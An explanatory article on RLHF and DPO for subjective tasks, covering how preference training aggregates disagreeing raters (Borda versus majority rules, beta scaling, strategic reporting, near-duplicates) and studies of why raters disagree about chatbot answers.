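# Preference optimisation for subjective tasks: training on human judgements when no answer is correct

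## Preference training and tasks without a correct label

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training an AI model on people's choices between outputs. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks one. Training on many thousands of these picks makes the model more likely to produce the sort of answer people picked. The two standard forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Developers of language models usually apply them after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers of image and speech models use them too.

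In a subjective task, the label records how a person perceives or judges something, so two careful people can rightly differ. "Which of these two streets looks safer?" is an example. If 60 people in 100 pick the left-hand street, no further fact about how the streets look makes the other 40 wrong. Crime figures might settle which street *is* safer, but that is a different question. In arithmetic, by contrast, writing that 7 × 8 is 54 is a mistake however many people do it. The people who supply the judgements are the raters, though many papers call them annotators or labellers. The target population is the people whose judgements the model ought to reflect, and they may be quite different people from the raters.

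Whether a task is subjective depends on the question as much as on the material. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another group applied detailed written rules for hate speech and had a kappa of 0.78. A control group, given a short definition and no rules, had a kappa of 0.15. A company enforcing a content policy therefore has something close to a correct label for each post, because the policy defines it, whereas a researcher studying how people interpret the posts does not.

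### Making things and judging things

Preference training on subjective tasks has two uses. In one, the model generates something people will perceive, such as an image, a voice or a poem. In the other, it predicts or states a judgement, such as whether a remark is sexist.

A project in Montréal is a good current example of preference training for image generation. *LIVS* (2025) and a later dissertation, *The urban right to AI* (2026), describe how researchers used DPO to tune an image model on local people's judgements of pictures of public spaces. People judged the pictures on criteria such as comfort and invitingness, and planners could use the model's pictures in public consultations. For speech, *GSRM* (2026) presents a scoring model for training voice assistants and includes the questions its listeners answered about whether the intonation was jarring and whether the emotion fit the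 conversation.

Models can also be trained to predict subjective judgements. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) used DPO, among other methods, to train models to answer YES or NO to whether a tweet is sexist. *Conversational Voice Aesthetic Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Listeners* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from about ten people on each of 3,000 spoken responses, then trained a model to describe how a voice comes across, including its emotion and delivery. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) uses estimates of how safe streets look as an input to walking directions.

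A generator learns from pairs of images or recordings, while a predictor can learn from two labels for the same item. Mohammadi and colleagues built their pairs this way, with YES as the preferred output and NO as the rejected one. A predictor can also accurately represent disagreement, for example by estimating that about four people in ten would call a remark sexist, whereas an image generator asked for a bench has to draw a particular one.

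### RLHF, step by step

Researchers first developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later applied it to language. The best-known early application is InstructGPT, a precursor of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. Ordinary supervised training on those examples produced a starting model. This model then serves as a fixed reference model, from which later training must not move too far.

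Next come the comparisons. The model produces several answers to a request $x$, and raters say which they prefer. To turn choices into numbers, RLHF needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. If $\Delta$ is the score of $y_1$ minus the score of $y_2$, the chance that a person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta)$$

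where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic curve. Only the gap between the scores matters. With no gap the chance is 50%, a gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Adding 10 to every score for a request changes nothing.

A more general version multiplies the gap by a factor η (eta), the choice sharpness. Someone with a high η nearly always picks the option they value more, while someone with a low η often picks the other one. The standard formula fixes η at 1. This is harmless as long as everyone shares one set of scores, because comparisons can only determine the product of η and the gap.

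Nobody can observe the scores, so the developer trains a reward model to estimate them. This is a network, often a copy of the starting model with a new final layer, that reads a request and an output and returns one number. Training minimises the logistic loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the output the rater chose (the winner), $y_l$ is the one the rater passed over (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

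In the last step the language model trains against the reward model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn more, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ denotes the probability that the model in training gives to each possible output, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ denotes the same for the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is included because the reward model is reliable only on outputs resembling those that raters compared, and because the language model can otherwise collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer.

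β (beta) sets the strength of that pull towards the reference model. It matters more than its place at the edge of the formula suggests. Suppose two people in three pick A over B and the reward model captures this exactly, with a gap of log 2, or about 0.69. At the best solution of the objective with β = 1, the trained model's odds of producing A rather than B are twice the reference model's odds. With β = 0.1, the value Mohammadi and colleagues use in their DPO training, the odds are 2 to the power of 10 times the reference model's, or 1,024 times. A small β turns a modest lean in the data into a near-certainty in the output. (Some papers use the letter for the inverse quantity, so that a large β there means a weak pull.)

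### DPO: the same aim without a reward model

Reinforcement learning is costly and often unstable, and it keeps several large models in play at once. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round it with a piece of algebra. The RLHF objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

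The best model takes the reference model's probability for each output and multiplies it up or down according to the output's reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible output, which is hopeless in practice, but one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log \pi^*(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

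The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request. The awkward $Z(x)$ term is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. What remains is an implied score for each output, which depends only on the model in training and the reference model:

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Putting these scores into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss:

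$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded comparisons, each with a request $x$, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for the same output.
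- The difference between the two logarithms in $s_\theta$ therefore measures how much more likely the output has become since training began.
- β is the strength of the pull towards the reference model, as before, and σ is the logistic curve.

The language model's implied score $s_\theta$ replaces the reward model's score, so training doesn't require a separate reward model. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The step is larger when the implied scores rank the two in the wrong order. Because the loss uses a fixed set of comparisons, the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

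### One score for everybody

The score $r(x,y)$ depends on the request $x$ and the output $y$, but not on the person who chose. If Ana prefers the first of two outputs and Ben prefers the second, the Bradley–Terry model can only treat their choices as two tosses of the same weighted coin. DPO arrives at the score differently but has the same limitation. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the shared assumption that raters are interchangeable, that one underlying standard explains their choices, and that whatever it fails to explain is noise.

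That assumption is sensible for many tasks. Rafailov and colleagues open with a misconception that half of all people believe, and point out that nobody wants a model to assert it half the time. When a question has a correct answer, disagreement among raters is noise, and adding raters helps average it out. The assumption also suits a developer who has fixed a rule and wants it applied consistently, and it does little harm where people's preferences are nearly the same, as they probably are on whether an answer should be legible. Many tasks with a correct answer no longer need raters. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* lists reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose answers can be checked automatically, alongside preference tuning. If this division continues, a growing share of preference data will cover questions with no correct answer.

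A single quality score assumes that readers broadly agree, and on subjective tasks that assumption can fail. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared literary passages by expert writers with passages by prompted AI models. The 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly favoured the human writing on quality, while the 516 general readers favoured the AI writing, with odds of 1.82 to 1. Any single score must therefore contradict one of the groups. Scoring the groups separately would not solve the problem either, because the general readers hardly agreed among themselves, with a kappa of 0.08 on quality against 0.41 for the trained readers.

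When a reward model predicts human preferences poorly on a subjective task, people may disagree with each other, or the model may have failed to learn what they agree on. Low accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these problems. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of creative texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. Standard reward models picked the human-preferred text 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Generative reward models, which write out a judgement, did much better on the same pairs, so the data contained some shared preference that the standard models had missed.

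### How disagreement became information

The idea that disagreement between raters might be informative predates RLHF for language models and comes from research on annotation, the labelling of data by people. In 2015 the usual practice was to show more than 90% of examples to a single rater, which hides any disagreement, and to treat low agreement on the rest as a sign of bad instructions or careless work. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) criticised both practices with examples from medical text. One sentence said that antibiotics were in short supply, so people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Raters disagreed about whether it stated that antibiotics treat typhus, but they agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment, so their disagreement measured how vague the first sentence was.

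Aroyo and Welty went further, claiming that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, but their evidence does not require this. Readers can disagree about a vague sentence without every reading of every sentence being equally good. Later work accepted their finding without most of their claim about truth. Röttger and colleagues asked dataset builders to decide in advance whether they wanted to survey people's beliefs or apply one rule, since data collected without that decision serves neither purpose well. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that at most one side can be right. She still counted slips of attention as errors, and listed telling them apart from real variation as an open problem. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts that by 2023 the organisers of EXIST, a series of public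 competitions in detecting sexism, were releasing all six raters' labels for each tweet and scoring systems against the spread of labels as well as the majority.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values at large. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers and found that this was generally true. Most of the studies that trained language models on feedback relied on fewer than 100 people, and in one prominent dataset 20 people had supplied 80% of the feedback. Only nine papers out of 50 documented their raters properly. Kirk and colleagues argued that if "good" is subjective, researchers should ask raters how good a summary is for a particular person. They also asked for a pseudonymous rater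 ID on every judgement, because without one nobody can tell whether a 60–40 split came from two groups with different preferences or from raters who were each undecided.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that preference datasets should preserve variation for its own sake, as part of respecting plural values. *Selbstzweck* is German for "an end in itself". One can doubt this claim and still take the figures they cite seriously. In two public preference datasets, more than 30% of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were purely errors. Yet the major public datasets either had one rater per example or merged the votes into one label. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that researchers still widely treated disagreement as noise to remove.

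Many systems in 2026 also learn from written principles and from AI raters, which are models that apply the principles and choose in place of people. Berkeley CS 288's *Posttraining* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, lists both human and AI feedback as ordinary methods. The question of whose judgement counts remains, because people still have to agree on the principles and settle conflicts between them. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the same aggregation problem one level up. An AI rater may also strongly favour one side where people are divided. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an AI judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while human readers gave those stories 55% of their votes.

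## What standard RLHF and DPO do with disagreement

RLHF and DPO give each output a single score even when raters disagree, and under fairly clean conditions that score can be derived mathematically. If a developer uses pooled labels, which keep every rater's vote as a separate training example, Bradley–Terry training ranks the outputs by their average win rate. This is a voting rule called the Borda count. If the developer first replaces the votes with one majority label per pair, the same training follows a different voting rule and can pick a different winner. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that developers end up using such rules even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

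Suppose 100 raters compare three images of a public square. From best to worst, 55 rank them A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each row's image to each column's. An image's Borda score is the average of its row.

| | against A | against B | against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| **B** | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
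| **C** | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

More than half the raters rank A first, so A beats each rival head to head. But B has the highest Borda score, so training on the pooled labels favours B.

### Why the loss ranks by average win rate

Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought it to RLHF. The proof takes a few lines. Fix one request, let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer output $y$ to output $z$, and let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws outputs to compare. With unlimited data, the logistic loss is

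$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

Now change the score of a single output $y$ and see how the loss responds. The slope is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)}=D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-P(y\succ z)\big]$$

At the best scores $r^*$ every such slope is zero, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r^*(y)-r^*(z))\big]$$

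The left-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The right-hand side rises whenever $r^*(y)$ rises, because the logistic curve always slopes upwards. An output with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, which is the theorem. (An output compared with itself counts as a tie and makes no difference.)

The equation also shows what training gets right and what it can get wrong. It matches each output's *average* win rate but need not match any particular contest. Solving it for the three images gives B a reward of 0.53, A a reward of 0 and C a reward of −0.99. The fitted model's predictions are then:

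| Contest | Raters' actual split | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 45–55 | 63–37 |
| A against C | 55–45 | 73–27 |
| B against C | 100–0 | 82–18 |

All three predictions are wrong by 18 percentage points, and the errors cancel in the averages. The first error changes which image ranks highest. If the reference model produces the three images equally often, the optimal model under the RLHF objective with β = 1 produces B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. With β = 0.1, it produces B more than 99% of the time and almost never produces A, the image that most people ranked first.

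*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimum whenever the reward loss has a finite minimum, even if people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. In both methods, the Borda score controls how much more likely an output becomes relative to the reference model. An output that the reference model almost never produces can therefore have the best score and still be rare after training.

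The theorem has conditions:

- The developer knows the vote share for every pair, in effect from unlimited comparisons.
- Each pair goes to a random sample of the same population. If residents judge some pairs and planners judge others, the win rates mix two electorates.
- The reward model can give every output its own score, with no constraint linking one score to another.
- The loss has a finite minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee one by adding a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the Borda order intact.

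No real project meets all of these conditions. With finite data and a neural network, training pushes towards the Borda ranking but may not reach it, and the third condition matters a good deal.

### Averaging win rates, not strength of feeling

People often describe RLHF as learning the "average preference", which is accurate only if it means an average of win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an equivalent description, in which the fraction of alternatives that an output beats is calculated for each rater and then averaged over raters. Image B beats half of its rivals for 55 people and all of them for 45, so its average is again 0.725. This calculation does not take into account how strongly each person preferred one output to another.

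Suppose 80 people are mildly against an output, valuing it at −1 each compared with the alternative, and 20 are strongly for it, at +10 each. The average is +1.2, so a developer who wanted the greatest total satisfaction would choose it. If the 20 valued it at only +1, the average would be −0.6 and the developer should reject it. The choice data would be the same in both cases, with 80 votes to 20 against the output. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no learning procedure can always recover the ranking by average value.

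That calculation assumed that everyone always picks what they value more. If choices are noisy, the votes reflect some information about how strongly people feel, because people who barely care will sometimes pick the option they value less. With a choice sharpness of η = 1, the 80 mild opponents would vote for the output about 27% of the time, and the split would narrow to roughly 58–42. The majority would still be against it, and a developer couldn't tell whether the split came from 20 passionate people or a nearly indifferent population.

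Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises American high-school students on applying to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly benefits the majority but deprives low-income students of information that could decide whether they can afford college.

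Strength of feeling may not always deserve weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a rule that ignores intensity at least gives nobody a reason to exaggerate it. They also prove that if opinions scatter around each output's average in the same way for every output, Bradley–Terry training does rank outputs by average value. That condition may nearly hold for many factual tasks, but it describes taste poorly, because some outputs are inoffensive and others divide people sharply.

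Their simulation shows that divisive options can score lower than options people agree on, even when their average value is higher. Each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values the option at exactly $a$. From 0.8 upwards, half the population values it at $2a$ and the other half at zero, so its average value is still $a$. The Borda score nevertheless drops from about 0.90 just below the threshold to about 0.45 just above it. Scores from ordinary preference training closely followed the Borda score rather than the average value. Halpern and colleagues describe the same tendency as a preference for broad acceptability, and report the classic complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones. This is a serious drawback in a model that makes images or writes stories, but it may be what people want from one that designs a shared public square.

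The Borda winner can also have a lower average value than another option and lose to it by majority vote. In the three-image example, suppose the 55 value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, while the 45 value them at 0, 2 and 1. A has by far the highest average value (5.5, against 1.45 for B) and beats both B and C by majority vote. Pooled labels still favour B, because the choices are the same as before.

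Differences between people are only one source of this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the question the rater had in mind. They tested its effect on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They had reward models score pairs of answers to "jailbreak" requests, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, and one trained only on the helpfulness choices did so 52.4% of the time. The model trained on the pooled data did so 25.1% of the time, a compromise that neither group of raters had been told to make. The same mixture would arise if some raters silently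 read "Which square looks better?" as a question about beauty and others as one about usefulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of scores instead of one.

### Majority labels change the winner

Halpern and colleagues note that prominent projects often train on majority labels instead of pooled ones. In the example, the labels become "A beats B", "A beats C" and "B beats C". Every win rate is now 0 or 1, so an output's Borda score is the fraction of contests it wins, which is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. Ranking candidates by the number of majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule, and it chooses A.

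So the same hundred people, asked the same questions, favour B or A depending on a step that many developers would regard as data cleaning. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents a similar case as a counter-intuitive failure of RLHF: five people choose a colour, three put blue first, and the Borda count picks red. That judgement is open to argument, because everyone in the three-image example ranks B first or second, while 45 people rank A last. A planner who wanted an image that nobody hates could reasonably prefer B, but it is hard to defend choosing between A and B by accident.

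*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF does respect majorities when each pair gets only one rater, including by ranking first any output that beats all the others. But the "majority" for each pair is then whoever happened to be asked, and a lone rater comparing A with B would pick B 45% of the time. The result is therefore only limited reassurance on a subjective task. A large dataset may still contain many similar pairs, each with a different rater, and a network that treats those pairs alike will in effect pool their votes.

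### Raters can gain by misreporting

In a Borda count, voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival lower than they really would. This weakness is well known, and Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that RLHF shares it. Suppose the 55 people who want A claim to rank the images A, C, B, although they actually prefer B to C. A's score stays at 0.55, B's falls from 0.725 to 0.45, and C's rises to 0.50, so A wins. A would win even if only 36 of the 55 did this.

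The other 45 people prefer C to A, so once they see B losing, they can respond by claiming to rank the images C, B, A. C then scores 0.725 and wins. Both groups have acted sensibly given what the other did, but training now favours an image that all 100 people consider worse than B.

Majority labels would protect A here, because 45 people can't overturn 55 by reporting falsely, but they don't solve the problem in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which An and Du list among the classic limits on voting, shows that with three or more possible winners, every deterministic rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a false report.

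How much this matters depends on who the raters are. A crowd worker who sees two images at a time, doesn't know which other images are in the set and will never use the model has little reason to rate strategically. Residents who know that a model will produce pictures for a consultation about their own street have more reason to do so, and might well talk to each other. The theory establishes that the incentive exists, and the worked example shows that raters have to coordinate to exploit it.

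### How a 60–40 split becomes 98–2

The aggregation rule decides which output comes out ahead. How far ahead depends on the labels and, as the earlier example of a two-to-one vote showed, on β. Take a single contested pair in which 60% of raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $d$ be the gap between their implied scores in DPO. With pooled labels, the average loss on this pair is

$$-0.6\,\log\sigma(d)-0.4\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

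Its slope is $\sigma(d)-0.6$, which is zero when $d=\log(0.6/0.4)=\log 1.5$. The gap is also β times the change in the log-odds between the two outputs since training began. Putting these together,

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\times 1.5^{\,1/\beta}$$

If the reference model produces both equally often, β = 1 reproduces the vote at 60–40. With β = 0.1 the factor is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, and the split becomes roughly 98–2. The same formula with other vote shares gives the following probabilities of producing the preferred output:

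| Vote share | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

With pooled labels, the training optimum still depends on the vote share, even when a small β exaggerates that share. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this exaggeration "preference collapse".

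Their main argument is that the other factor in the formula, the reference model's odds, distorts the result even when β = 1 and the reward model is perfect. If the reference model produces $y_2$ nine times as often as $y_1$, and people vote 60–40 for $y_1$, the trained model will produce $y_1$ only about 14% of the time. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from a reference version of Llama-2-7B, an open language model, and found that it usually gave one answer in the pair nearly all the probability. The reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra word multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, which makes long answers far less likely than short ones. Stopping training early, a common precaution, reduces the distortion but cannot remove it, because the optimum itself is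 skewed.

The proposed remedy replaces the penalty for departing from the reference model with a reward for variety (the entropy of the outputs), chosen so that the optimum matches the reward model's vote shares exactly. In its pure form, this made the smaller of the two models tested, OPT-1.3B, produce gibberish. A modified version, which applies the variety reward only to outputs that are reasonably likely under the reference model, cut the measure of mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. That measure compares the language model with the reward model, not with people, so if the reward model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A when 45% do, a language model that matches it will reproduce the error.

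### Majority labels remove the brake

With a majority label, the loss on the 60–40 pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$. This keeps falling as $d$ grows, so no finite gap minimises it, and the optimum gives the losing output zero probability for any β. Pairs that split 51–49 and 99–1 supply identical training data.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified this as a general weakness of DPO. The pull towards the reference model gets weaker as the recorded preferences get more one-sided, and at 100–0 it has no effect on the optimum. One-sided records are easy to get by chance. If 80% of people prefer an output, three random raters will all choose it 51% of the time. A developer who keeps every vote but collects only one per pair still faces the same problem, because a single vote is always unanimous.

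They demonstrated it on a toy task with three outputs, comparing each pair once. The first output beat both others, and the second beat the third. DPO drove the probability of the first output to 1 at every value of β they tried. Real training runs are less extreme because developers stop early and a network that has seen many similar pairs with conflicting labels can't easily push all the gaps to infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is also somewhat protected, because developers deliberately keep the reward model from fitting its data too closely. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this protection.

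Their alternative is identity preference optimisation (IPO). The infinite gap arises because the Bradley–Terry model converts a vote share into log-odds, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. IPO uses the vote share itself, which can't exceed 1. For two outputs that start out equally likely, with every rater choosing the first, IPO's optimum produces it 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. The developer's choice of β has regained its effect. On a 60–40 pair with pooled labels, the corresponding figures are about 52% and 73%. (IPO's scores are on a narrower scale, so the same β doesn't mean quite the same thing as in DPO.)

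IPO fixes runaway confidence but doesn't change how disagreement is treated. It maximises an output's average win rate against the comparison set, which is the Borda score, so it still favours B over A on pooled labels. Given majority labels, it treats the 60–40 pair as unanimous because it can't recover the discarded votes.

### The other outputs in the set

An image's Borda score depends on which other images the raters saw. Without image C, A beats B by 0.55 to 0.45. With C included, B wins, even though every rater ranks C directly below B, as they would if C were a copy of B with a small flaw. Adding a slightly worse copy of an image can therefore be enough to make the original win.

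Exact copies are easy to delete, but Halpern and colleagues explain that models also generate near-duplicates, because they tend to repeat a few answers with small changes of wording. An image model that keeps producing the same composition has the same problem. Near-duplicates shift the result even when raters can't tell them apart. If the comparison set contains B, C and nine near-identical versions of A, and raters split evenly between those versions, each version of A scores 0.510 and B scores 0.505. The winner has changed again, only because of how often the generator drew one picture.

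Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that weights each output by how much of the space of possible outputs lies closer to it than to any other candidate. A group of near-copies therefore shares roughly the weight of one output. Procaccia and colleagues prove that training with these weights is stable when near-duplicates are added, provided that preferences vary smoothly between similar outputs. The developer still has to choose a measure of similarity, and on a subjective task that choice is a judgement about perception. Two photographs of a street may be almost identical by a computed measure but feel quite different to someone who notices that a lamp is broken in one of them.

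### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one output to another, a sensible rule should rank the preferred output higher. The Borda count always does, but a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss may not if it has to score outputs by their features instead of giving each its own independent score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for linear reward models, which score an output by a weighted sum of its features. One common type of reward model is linear in this sense because the developer trains only a final linear layer on a fixed language model's internal representation of the text.

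A constructed example shows how this can happen. The example describes four images by how colourful and how green they are. Sixty raters like colour, 40 dislike it equally strongly, and all 100 mildly like greenery. The 60 rank the images P, Q, S, R and the 40 rank them S, R, Q, P. Fitting a linear reward model to all their votes gives a weight of about +0.16 for colour and −0.30 for greenery.

| Image | Colour | Greenery | Fitted score |
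|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Q | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

Every rater prefers S to R, but the model ranks R higher because of how it fits the other pairs. P beats Q and Q beats R, both by 60–40, so the loss is lowest when the two score gaps are about equal. But P has only one more unit of colour than Q, while Q has four more than R. A colour weight large enough for the first gap makes the second far too large, and a negative weight on greenery reduces it. The unanimous preference for S does little to prevent this, because S and R differ so little that misranking them adds almost nothing to the loss.

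The reversed pair is trivial, but the wrong weight affects every image the model scores from then on. An image with no colour and two units of greenery would get −0.60, well below R, although all 100 raters would prefer it to R.

Ge and colleagues' theorem covers a wide family of convex losses, so replacing the logistic loss with another common one does not avoid the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates their counterexample, in which a linear model could have reproduced the majority's ranking of all six candidates, but the fitted model did not. Switching to majority labels doesn't help either. Ge and colleagues show that every linear rule based only on majority preferences must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work by Hollender and Kraiczy shows that richer types of model can fail in the same way.

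These proofs show that bad cases exist, but they don't estimate how often a large network trained on real preferences would meet one. Current networks have far more than two features to work with, which should make such forced trade-offs rarer. A developer can check for them by holding out pairs on which all the raters agreed and counting how many the trained reward model ranks in the wrong order.

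## Finding out whether raters really disagree

A voting rule treats each vote as a preference that the rater really holds, but votes can come about in other ways. Suppose 100 people compare two pictures of a public square and split 60–40. Several things could have happened, and each calls for a different response:

- The raters have different tastes, perhaps because some like open paving and others like trees. The developer should keep every vote, since this is the variation the model has to represent.
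- They read the question differently, some judging beauty and others usefulness. The developer should rewrite the question or ask two questions.
- Many of them have no settled opinion and picked whatever caught their eye. The developer should ask more carefully, allow "no preference" as an answer, and give unstable answers less weight.
- Some of them made mistakes, such as misreading the instructions or clicking on the wrong picture. Xu and colleagues note that better training, clearer guidelines and better interfaces can often reduce these. Any mistakes that still get through should come out of the data.

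A subjective task will usually produce a mixture of these. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn.

One round of voting can't show whether raters have different tastes or are just undecided. If 60 people firmly prefer the left-hand picture and 40 firmly prefer the right-hand one, two raters picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If all 100 are instead undecided, and each has a 60% chance of picking the left-hand picture, the agreement rate is also 52%. The difference shows only when the same people vote again. Everyone in the first group repeats their choice, while only 52% of people in the second do.

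### What people disagree about in chatbot answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual votes behind two datasets of chatbot answers that had previously been available only with merged labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters, who either marked one answer as slightly or significantly better or called a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five raters, who scored every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

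"Diverging Preferences" counts a pair of answers as contested if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. Raters had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to about 160%.

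| What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| What an underspecified prompt was asking for | 20% | 22% |
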